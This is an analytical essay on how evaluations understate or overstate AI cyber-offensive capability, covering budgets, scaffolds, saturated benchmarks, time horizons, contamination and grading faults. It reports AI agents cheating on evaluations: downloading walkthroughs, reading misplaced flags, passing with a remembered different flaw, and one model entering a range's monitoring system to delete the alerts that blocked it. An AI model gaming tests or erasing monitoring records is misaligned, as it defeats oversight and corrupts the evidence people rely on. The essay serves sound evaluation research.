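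A pass@k score from identical attempts can also understate what a moderately careful attacker could achieve, because an attacker can learn from failure. Wei and colleagues had a model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt. This added only one step per attempt, and the model solved more tasks than it did by simply trying again.

Many short attempts cannot replace a long one if the task takes many tokens to complete. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with 10 million tokens each would use 100 million in total, but all ten would stop well short of the 30 million a successful run requires. McFadyen and colleagues tested this trade-off outside cybersecurity. Their closest comparison to cyber tasks is TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. One attempt with the full 10 million tokens solved 65.7% of the tasks on average, while ten attempts sharing the same total solved 72.0%. Splitting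 the budget helped only when the total was between 5 and 10 million tokens, and one of the newest models, Opus 4.6, did better with a single long run. Testers therefore need to vary the length and the number of attempts separately.

### Scaffolds, tools and retraining

The study by Wei and colleagues is also useful because it changes one part of the setup at a time. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small model with public weights, on 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. With the original setup, the model solved 58% of the tasks on a single attempt.

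For the retraining experiment, the model attempted 54 other tasks from the same competition. The researchers then trained it on its 33 successful runs, without adding any outside knowledge. After five passes through these runs, the model did better on the test tasks than the original, however many attempts they allowed. After ten passes, its attempts were too similar, so trying many times helped less. In another experiment, the model proposed changes to its own scaffold, and some of the revised scaffolds beat the original, though the results were noisy.

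The best method improved on the baseline score by more than 40% in relative terms, using less than $36 of computing. Some of that gain came from extra attempts, since the baseline allowed only one. The tasks were also easy and the model was weak by current standards, so the percentage probably doesn't carry over to today's leading models. But the experiment shows that an attacker can improve on a standard setup without much money, expertise or data. Retraining is a particular concern for models with public weights, because anyone can do it and the developer can't stop them after release.

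Other studies suggest that a better scaffold can matter more than a larger budget. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a system in which one agent analyses a program and another tries to exploit it. The system succeeded on 59.3% of tasks. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded on 38.4% with its default budget, 45.8% with four times as many tokens, and 46.3% with the same token cap as AgentXploit. The extra tokens closed less than half of the gap. AgentXploit's developers made the comparison, and they had more reason to improve their own scaffold than Codex's.

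Combining scaffolds can help too. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports testing one model with several scaffolds on 33 challenges from Cybench, a public CTF benchmark. The model solved 15 with the best single scaffold, 17 when the solves from four scaffolds were combined, and 19 when different scaffolds could share what they found. These differences are only a few challenges, and running four scaffolds also gives the model more attempts. Still, a tester who tried only the best scaffold would have missed four challenges the model could solve.

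Evidence from ordinary programming shows a smaller effect. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the scaffold altered a model's success rate by at most eight percentage points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40. This mainly affects cost when the budget is generous, but on a tight budget a wasteful scaffold may use up the tokens before the model solves the task. A small budget and a weak scaffold can therefore hide more capability together than either would alone.

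The advantage of elaborate scaffolds may not last. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a scaffold for automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), points out that models may learn to do what scaffolds now do for them. In software engineering, a leading model already gets competitive results with a minimal scaffold. If the same happened in penetration testing, simple scaffolds would hide less capability, but testers would have to check this for each new model.

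Outsiders drew more capability out of GPT-5, for example, than its developer had. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, the company reported that it did about as well as the older o3 on CTFs and could not solve any cyber-range scenario unaided. Soon afterwards, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that their penetration-testing company had put GPT-5 into its own system, which has tools built for language models, agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw, and a coordinator that directs them. GPT-5 scored 79% on the company's internal benchmark, compared with 55% for a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. It also broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same limited time.

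XBOW had a product to sell. It also compared GPT-5 with other models in its own system, not with GPT-5 in OpenAI's, so its results don't measure how much OpenAI missed. But they do show a difference between GPT-5 and o3, which had looked about equal in OpenAI's tests, because de Moor and Ziegler had got little out of o3. They did not dispute OpenAI's assessment that GPT-5 fell short of the High threshold, and OpenAI had warned that its results were probably lower bounds.

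More reasoning does not always help. De Moor and Ziegler once saw an agent running DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, think for many minutes about a supposed flaw before sending a single request to the website. The exploit it eventually wrote targeted entirely the wrong places. Finding vulnerabilities often requires exploration, and a model can waste its budget on planning before it has learned anything about the target. Testers therefore need to try several levels of reasoning effort instead of assuming that the highest will score best.

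### Refusals and human help

Refusals can also hide ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the firm's tests of the model without the cyber safeguards used in the released version. The model found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. These results are more relevant to someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards, since they do not show what an ordinary user could do with the safeguards on.

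A real attacker can step in when a model gets stuck, and a test without people cannot measure what the two could do together. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2-Codex was strong on individual problems but unreliable at ordering the steps of a long attack and adapting when something went wrong. An experienced hacker could do much of that ordering and adapting. The two might then complete an attack that the model could not complete alone and that would have taken the hacker much longer without it.

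Novices can contribute less, but better tools may make up for it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which people had eight hours to work on difficult CTFs with the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. Even those with some background in cybersecurity found the challenges very hard. RAND reports that people without cyber expertise can now solve all of them by using agents, which can run commands themselves. The models also improved over that period, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the tools. Either way, if a developer tested only a chatbot in 2025, its findings about novices are out of date.

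### Should testers cap the budget?

AISI has a good reason to keep its 2.5-million-token limit. If it gave each new model a larger budget, it could not tell how much of the improvement came from the model. AISI later tested GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, again with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task, and found that it performed about as well as the most capable models released four months earlier. A fixed budget works well for this kind of comparison, even if all the scores are too low.

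Cost is a weaker reason to set a low limit, at least for large developers. In the joint study, attempts under AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which is very little for a company deciding whether to release a leading model. Some of Irregular's harder challenges cost nearly $100 per attempt. Tasks that would take a person weeks could cost far more, and testers with small grants may have to set a low limit.

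Another argument for a cap is that attackers have limited budgets too. A teenager cannot spend as much as an intelligence agency, so a low-budget score may be a fair guide to what the teenager could do. Irregular has proposed a useful measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If $1 attempts succeed 1% of the time, $10 attempts 40% of the time, and $50 attempts 50% of the time, the cost per success is $100, $25 and $100 respectively.

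A criminal who wants as many victims as possible would choose the $10 attempts. AISI suggests that testers could also set their budget at the cheapest point. That is sensible for estimating what ordinary crime might cost, but it would be a mistake for ruling out a capability. An attacker who cares about one particular target will pay for the $50 attempts, and a test that stopped at $10 would miss the tasks that only $50 attempts can solve.

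Attackers' limits may also loosen quickly. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) reports an experiment in which agents built more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. He argues that we should prepare for attacking groups to be limited mainly by how many tokens they can use, rather than how many hackers they employ. If prices fall, a developer could be right on release day that an attack is too expensive for criminals but wrong a year later, even though the model has not changed.

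The best answer to these arguments is to report a curve showing the success rate at every budget up to a high limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for cyber tasks by setting a maximum cost per run and calculating how often the model had succeeded by each lower cost. The curve includes the low-budget score, so it keeps the benefits of a fixed cap. Readers can compare models at the same budget and look up the success rate at the budget a particular attacker could afford. If the curve is still rising at the limit, they know the test stopped too soon.

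AISI now tests leading models at several budgets. It is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve additional tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. In 2025, Wei and colleagues had similarly asked testers to increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving, and to publish the evidence that it has. But the score may stop improving because the scaffold, rather than the model, has reached its limit. To rule out a capability, testers should therefore repeat the tests with other scaffolds, including some built by professional penetration testers.

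## What can a test tell us once models solve nearly all of it?

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The score still gives a lower bound on ability, provided the successes were genuine. But it gives no upper bound, because a model that can barely solve the hardest task gets the same full marks as a far better one. Once a model solves every task, trying harder to make it succeed reveals nothing more.

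A perfect score on a small test sets only a weak lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose a model solves all six tasks in a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks. At 95% confidence, the lower limit on the share of the pool it can solve is 0.05^(1/6), or about 61%, so it may fail nearly four in ten tasks of the same kind. To show a success rate of at least 99% at the same confidence level, a tester would need 299 successes without a failure. Running the same six tasks repeatedly would show only how reliably the model solves those six. However many of these tasks the model solves, the results don't show whether it can solve harder ones.

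Tasks that a model nearly always solves are also a poor way to compare models. In a standard statistical model of test scores, the information one attempt gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task the AI model solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 99% of the time, so a tester needs about 25 times as many attempts at the easier task to learn the same amount. A task the AI model solves only 1% of the time is just as uninformative, because p(1 − p) has the same value.

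In 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview looked more alike than they were, partly because many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were close to saturated, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. The April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but its scores could not rise much higher. Some testers had also used an earlier version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5.

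Saturation also undermines one of the two methods the Frontier Model Forum describes for ruling out a capability, which is to show that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe. On a saturated test, a new model will look no stronger than its predecessor even if it is much stronger. A developer that relies on such comparisons should therefore decide in advance the score above which it will no longer treat the test as reassuring.

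### How quickly the tests ran out

Models took about two years to solve nearly all of Cybench, a public set of CTF challenges. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that top scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most of the increase in the last few months of that period. Claude Mythos Preview then reached a pass@1 of 100%. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber results in that model's system card, notes that Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure constraints. By the same calculation as before, solving 35 out of 35 gives a lower limit of about 92% for the true success rate.

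Scores on Irregular's private challenges rose even faster. The hardest group requires a model to combine several vulnerabilities or work out an undocumented protocol. Models scored near zero on this group until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. The results come from different models and scaffolds, so they do not show the progress of any one system. While scores on the hard group stayed near zero, models were improving steadily on the easy and medium challenges. A suite therefore needs tasks at many levels of difficulty to give warning of a jump like this one.

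Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a warning from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, Armadin regarded those benchmarks as useless. Armadin sells AI red-teaming, and its agents had extra training and help from human experts, so Slater's account is better evidence of what a skilled team can get from a model than of what the models can do alone.

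A saturated test can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level and rank weaker models. This matters for models with public weights, which tend to trail the leading models by some months. A test that is too easy for the leading models may be well suited to detecting when a public-weight model reaches a level they passed earlier.

### AISI's time horizons

AISI's time-horizon suite was meant to track progress over several generations of models. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster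 trend.

The evidence for rapid growth before those two models is fairly good. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from results that another organisation, METR, collected on a different set of tasks, in software.

The estimates for the newest models are much less reliable. AISI had few timed human attempts at its six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The limit keeps horizons measurable, but a model that runs out of tokens may still have the skill to complete the task. A horizon that depends on such failures therefore partly measures how efficiently the model uses tokens.

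Six tasks are also too few to average out the differences between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. AISI's six longest tasks could easily be easier or harder for models, on average, than is typical for tasks of their length.

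Models had slightly more left to solve in AISI's cyber ranges. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which made it the first model to complete both ranges. AISI is now building harder ranges and adding active defences.

### Why the horizon becomes unstable

METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. The curve, called a logistic curve, can take this form:

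P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

The estimate of the horizon, h, stays finite only if the model fails some tasks. If it solves every task, raising h always makes the curve fit the results slightly better, so there is no best estimate. The tester knows only that the horizon is longer than the longest task.

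A few failures may not be enough to estimate a model's horizon reliably. For example, two very different curves could fit the results from a suite whose longest task is 12 hours. One has a horizon of 24 hours and falls steeply (b = 4.25), while the other has a horizon of 768 hours and falls gently (b = 0.72). Both predict success on about 95% of 12-hour tasks, and they never differ by more than three percentage points on shorter ones. A tester would need a great many tasks to tell the curves apart, even though one horizon is 32 times the other. A single failure on a short task, perhaps because the task was broken, can flatten the fitted curve and lengthen the estimated horizon, making the model look more capable.

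Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A government could not plan much around a range from less than a day's work to more than a week's.

### METR's old and new tasks

METR had anticipated this problem and expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, as *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported in January. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new tasks lowered the upper limit of the time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central figure to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger suite as nearly saturated.

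The next month, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR thought the suite could still distinguish a much stronger model from the best publicly known ones, but could not measure precisely how much stronger it was. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

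In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% success level, and that plenty of room would remain at 80% or 95%. He is right that a stricter standard gives a shorter horizon, which more of the tasks can help measure. The stricter standard is also more useful to someone deciding whether to hand a day's programming to a model. But an attacker who can retry in private does not need a model that works 80% of the time, so the stricter horizon could be well measured and still miss the danger. A stricter standard also would not have helped with AISI's suite, which already used the 80% level and whose longest tasks Mythos Preview never failed. METR adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

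Each doubling of a time horizon may also not reflect the same gain in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AISI's cyber tasks have a similar flat stretch, some of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may have come from models crossing it. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, which would be in the middle of that stretch. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on cyber tasks, so this is only a possibility.

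Another objection is that developers train their models on the sort of task METR uses. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the earlier suite, points out that many of the tasks in the length range that mattered at the time were cybersecurity CTFs and machine-learning exercises, which OpenAI had openly targeted for its coding models. With only 14 tasks in that range, one or two extra successes would lengthen the horizon considerably. The post does not accuse developers of training for the graph, but the more closely their training resembles the test, the less we can infer from the horizon about other work. The objection is weaker for cyber risk, because practising exploitation makes a model better at it whatever the reason for the practice.

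By November 2026, METR had harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. This figure should not be plotted on the same trend line as the spring estimate. If the horizon had been 16 hours in March and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 75 hours by November. Either the spring estimate was too high, or the new tasks are harder for models than old ones of the same length, or both. The new tasks made it possible to measure horizons again, but the trend is less useful now that its earlier and later points come from different tasks.

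METR also added tasks that a program cannot mark. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still fail many tasks like this, but the score depends on the judges. These tasks also mostly concern AI research, so they do not make up for the shortage of long cyber tasks.

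### The tests that developers retired

In September 2026, OpenAI retired its internal CTF set and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. It had used both to assess whether models had reached the High threshold. It also replaced VulnLMP, another test from its earlier system cards, with newer automated tests and expert-led assessments.

Models already solve nearly all of some of the replacement tests. The table shows how much of each test was still unsolved when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Most of the figures come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, and those for Sandbox Bench come from OpenAI.

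| Test | What the model must do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | 78.5% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how compiled programs behave without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software of the kind used to contain AI agents | 4.5% | 45.5% |
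| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | Exploit recently disclosed flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |

The SRE-Bench figures are for a single attempt. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2%, so SRE-Bench leaves little room to measure further gains for an attacker who can retry. ExploitBench was saturated even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, though the model may have remembered some of the flaws, which would inflate the score. The last three tests in the table have the most room for improvement. However, Sandbox Bench has only 22 challenges, and Astra went from one success to ten in a single generation. Another gain of nine would bring it to 19.

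Anthropic has also changed which tests it emphasizes. In its summary of the cyber results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names four tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. It omits Cybench, which is unsurprising after the perfect score earlier in the year. Two of the four are also on OpenAI's list. This makes the companies' results easier to compare, but both lose part of their evidence when models solve nearly all of a shared public test.

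### FrontierCyber

Testers can only plant flaws they can think of, which limits how hard their tests can be. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a suite that avoids this limit by testing models on real phones, databases, networks and other software, with their normal protections in place. The testers don't plant flaws or tell the model where to look.

For each challenge, Irregular fixes the system, the goal (such as reading a protected file) and the starting position, including the model's tools and its time or token budget. The model may take any route and proves success by recovering a hidden value that only a break-in would reveal. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, and Irregular marks these separately because they test exploitation rather than discovery. The suite could still measure substantial further progress in September, when GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges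 and none of the seven in the hardest group.

Since nobody knows the solution in advance, Irregular has to predict how difficult each challenge will be. It had experience of this from SOLVE, an earlier scoring system that leading developers had been using for 18 months when Irregular published *Introducing SOLVE+*. For FrontierCyber, it considers how readable the code is, how thoroughly people have already searched it, how often flaws have turned up, how many steps an attack would probably take, and how strong the protections are. It then rates the challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. After the run, it compares the prediction with what the models achieved.

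A model can also earn credit without reaching the goal. Irregular leaves markers in the system that show how far the model got. For example, a web browser on a phone should not be able to detect which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model that has access only to the browser, the model has probably found a flaw. Partial credit matters a lot near the top of the scale, where two models may both fail a challenge even though one nearly solved it.

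Real software changes constantly, so Irregular records each evaluation against a dated snapshot that specifies the challenges, software versions, goals and scoring rules.

This design avoids the ceiling of older tests, but the results are harder to interpret because the predicted difficulty is a guess. Irregular accepts that any single prediction may be wrong, so it judges a model on the whole suite. This averages out scattered errors, but not an error that affects many challenges in the same way. If Irregular overrates the difficulty of phone challenges in general, adding more of them will not correct the error.

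The models' results can only partly test the predictions. When a model solves an Elite challenge, the model may be exceptional or the challenge may never have been Elite. Irregular's experts can examine the techniques the model used to help decide which. When every model fails a challenge, Irregular cannot tell whether it is very hard or impossible, and there is no successful technique to examine. Yet a developer would use those failures as evidence to rule out a capability. Even if all seven Elite challenges were solvable, seven failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that could solve about 35% of such challenges.

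Progress is hard to track over time because a snapshot gets easier as people publish flaws and techniques. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* notes that a model tested in September may therefore score well above one tested in June even if it is no better. Irregular's rule is to compare models only on the same snapshot and at the same time. To measure a trend, it would have to rerun the older models whenever it tested a new one, and developers may have withdrawn some of them by then. The test also becomes less useful as models find new flaws, because Irregular reports these to the companies responsible. Once a company publishes a fix, finding the same flaw no longer shows that a model can discover unknown ones.

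The last difficulty is the equipment and time these tests require. Irregular needs racks of physical devices that it can reset after each run, and experts who can judge an unfamiliar attack. An AI agent helps the experts read the records, but they have to grade a sample of runs themselves to calibrate it. Even METR, which scores most of its tasks automatically, usually needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, partly because people check the runs that look suspicious. A developer facing a release date may be tempted to skip the expert review and count only the challenges the model completed. It would then lose the partial results, which are the best available evidence of how close the model came to completing the others.

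## How do remembered answers and faulty grading distort scores?

A high score shows ability only if the model solved the tasks itself and the grader judged its work correctly. Neither is safe to assume in cyber tests. Test designers like to use real vulnerabilities and old competition puzzles because they are realistic and usually known to be solvable, but this also means the answers are often public.

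### How answers leak

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's tasks or answers. When maintainers fix a flaw in open-source software, the fix appears in the public code, and researchers often publish an explanation or a working exploit. CTF competitors post write-ups of their solutions. The recent web pages used to train a model may include all of this.

A model can also find an answer during the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this solution contamination, and it can affect even tasks newer than the model's training data. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved some Cybench challenges by downloading walkthroughs and searching them for the flag. Agents also found a flag in a configuration file that CAISI had accidentally left within their reach. Such successes were rare. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, put them at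 0.3% or more of CAISI's Cybench runs. But they can matter a great deal on particular tasks. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), cheating produced every baseline pass on five of the 23 Cybench tasks used.

*CTFusion* (2026) tests agents on live competitions, before anyone has published solutions. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports that agents scored 6.3% on live challenges and 14.4% on an older public set. The live challenges may also have been harder, so remembered solutions may not explain the whole gap. In another comparison, giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions. Some of the gain may have been legitimate, since human hackers look up documentation too.

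Contamination makes a model look stronger than it is, so it is less of a problem when a developer is trying to rule out a capability than when the developer wants to show that a model has one or measure how much it has improved. Failure on a task whose solution the model has probably read is better evidence of inability than failure on a new task.

### ExploitBench and its fresh version

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, but no working exploit. A program then checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the flawed code to making the engine run any code the model supplies.

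OpenAI gave its models five attempts at each flaw. A model gets full credit for a flaw if it runs its own code in any attempt. Otherwise, it gets partial credit equal to the share of the 16 achievements it managed across the five attempts. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% therefore means that it ran its own code at least once on every flaw. In May, Lee and Brumley had reported that Claude Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws, with three attempts of up to 300 turns each. No other model they tested did so on more than one flaw.

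OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated Astra's result. In one task, Astra failed to build a working exploit for the flaw it was given, CVE-2023-6702. It then ran its code using a different published flaw that it recalled, CVE-2024-0517.

Lee and Brumley had tried to stop models from passing from memory. Their grader runs each submission three times and changes memory locations and secret values between runs, so an exploit that contains a copied address fails. This procedure rejected 429 submissions. They saw models recall general techniques, as a human researcher would, rather than copy exploits, but they did not claim to have ruled out memorisation. Astra's detour shows a gap in this defence. The grader's last check confirms that the model ran its own code, but not which flaw it used. An old version of V8 may contain several flaws that have since become public, so a model that remembers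 them has several ways to pass.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when fewer of its runs hit the test's limits. Astra's score was about seven times Sol's or a little over three times, depending on a setting unrelated to contamination.

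The original test gives partial credit, while the new one counts only full code execution. This difference affects Sol's 78.5% on the original test but not Astra's 100%, since Astra achieved code execution on every flaw. The scoring difference therefore doesn't explain Astra's fall to 39% on the new test, though memory may.

For Astra, the number of attempts matters more. The original score takes the best of five attempts, whereas the new score of 39.0% is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since counting how many of the 20 flaws a model exploited at least once would give a multiple of 5%. Astra's average on the original set could have been anywhere from 20%, if it succeeded on one attempt in five at each flaw, to 100%, if it succeeded every time. The new score of 39% lies within that range. It also means that Astra exploited at least eight of the 20 flaws in the new set, and perhaps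 all of them.

The new test also includes official Chrome releases for Linux, while the original uses the engine alone. It requires the model to exploit the specified flaw, so the detour that earned Astra credit on the original should not count. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may not permit code execution. If five of the 20 did not, a score of 39% would be 52% of the highest achievable score. With a sample of 20 flaws, the margin of error is up to about 21 percentage points either way.

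OpenAI could separate some of these effects by scoring Astra on both sets under the same rules. Any remaining gap would reflect both memory and difficulty. To measure the effect of memory alone, OpenAI would need to compare scores on flaws of similar difficulty from before and after the cutoff.

The new set still gives better evidence of skill than the perfect score does. In its announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI reported that the model found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. Nobody had reported these flaws before, so Astra could not have remembered a published exploit for them.

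### Grading errors in both directions

In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang distinguish two requirements for a valid test. The model should be able to complete a task only by using the skill in question, and the grader should record a success only when the model has completed the task. Their earlier version of CVE-Bench sometimes failed on both counts.

In one kind of task, the model had to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. An agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing a difficult example because it could contact the server directly, without tricking the application. In another kind, the grader checked the database's log for a certain command and counted it even if the database never ran it. Fixing the first fault lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%, and fixing the second by up to 32.5%.

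OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on version 1.0 of CVE-Bench in February 2026, though version 2.0 had come out by December 2025. The model's 90% score may therefore include some false successes. OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, because it had trouble moving the others to its own systems. The model's score on all 40 would have been 76.5% if it had always failed the six missing tasks and 91.5% if it had always solved them. Omitting tasks can raise or lower a score, so if a threshold fell between those two figures, it would be unclear whether the model had reached it.

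Graders can also reject correct work. SEC-bench Pro contains 183 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript engines. Its public grader runs the model's input on vulnerable and repaired versions of the engine, then checks whether the cause lies in the expected source files. OpenAI found that the grader could not trace causes accurately, which limited how high models could score. OpenAI added an AI agent that reads the record of the model's work and checks whether repairing the expected files stops the input from working.

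A simple formula shows how the two kinds of error combine:

recorded score = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

The measured score is s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f, where s is the true success rate, m is the share of correct solutions the grader rejects, and f is the share of failures it accepts. If m is 10% and f is zero, a model that solves every task scores 90%. If both are 5%, a model that solves 5% of the tasks scores 9.5%, nearly double its true rate. Accepting failures therefore distorts scores most on hard tests, where models fail most of the tasks, while rejecting correct solutions matters most on tests that are close to saturation.

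Broken tasks also lower every model's score when testers count them as failures. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) excluded nine faulty tasks from one public CTF set, InterCode-CTF. Seven of them depended on outside servers, several of which had shut down. Seven tasks in another set, NYU CTF Bench, had network faults, mostly because of missing configuration files.

The best count of faulty tasks comes from an audit of CyberGym, a widely used test with 1,507 tasks. In each task, the model must write an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not the repaired version. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks, or 22.4%. In 110 of these, the description and the patch both pointed to a different defect from the one in the reference crash report, so a model could follow its instructions and still reproduce the wrong bug.

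But inconsistent materials do not always make a task's score wrong, and the measured effect on the remaining tasks was modest. Ding and Wu checked one complete run by the model GLM-5.3. It passed 1,052 of the 1,169 tasks in which they had found no inconsistency, but 39 of those passes involved a different bug from the intended one. Not counting those 39 passes lowers the score from 90% to 87%. That difference would hardly change a judgement about the model's general ability, though it could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

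### Is an unintended solution an error or a skill?

GPT-5.3-Codex found unintended ways through two of OpenAI's cyber ranges. In the first, EDR Evasion, it set off so many alerts that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log left over from the range's setup, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and collected the flag. In the second, HTTPS Oracle, it was supposed to recover a password by breaking faulty encryption. Instead, it read the password in traffic going to a logging service.

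OpenAI closed both routes and tested the model again. GPT-5.3-Codex failed EDR Evasion but completed HTTPS Oracle by the intended method. The shortcuts had therefore hidden that the model lacked the skill tested in the first range but had the one tested in the second. OpenAI recorded passes in 12 of 15 ranges, or 80%. Counting the EDR Evasion shortcut as a pass would have raised this to 87%.

Patching a range also breaks comparisons with earlier models. OpenAI removed an unintended flaw from another range, Leaked Token, after finding it during the release of GPT-5.2-Codex. In the results table, GPT-5.2-Codex passed this range and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it. The newer model may have been no less capable, since it faced a harder version.

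OpenAI described the two shortcuts as realistic, and there is something to this. Companies do leave passwords in logs, and a real intruder would use them. The best way to decide is to ask whether the same route could exist in a real target. A forgotten key in a company's own logging system would pass this test. A key that exists only because the testers needed it to set up the range would not, although the skill of finding and using it might carry over. (Whether the model had permission to take the route is a separate question about its behaviour.)

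Whether such a success should count also depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Astra used a flaw it remembered to run its own code in an out-of-date JavaScript engine. That skill could help an attacker break into an outdated browser, though the test did not include a full browser. The success is only weak evidence that Astra can exploit a newly discovered flaw. CAISI found that GPT-4o had passed a CVE-Bench task by flooding a server with random data until it stopped responding, instead of sending a single specially formed request as intended. This is almost no evidence that the model can exploit a software flaw, although criminals do flood servers. Faults of this kind accounted for at least 4.8% of CAISI's runs on its internal version of the test.

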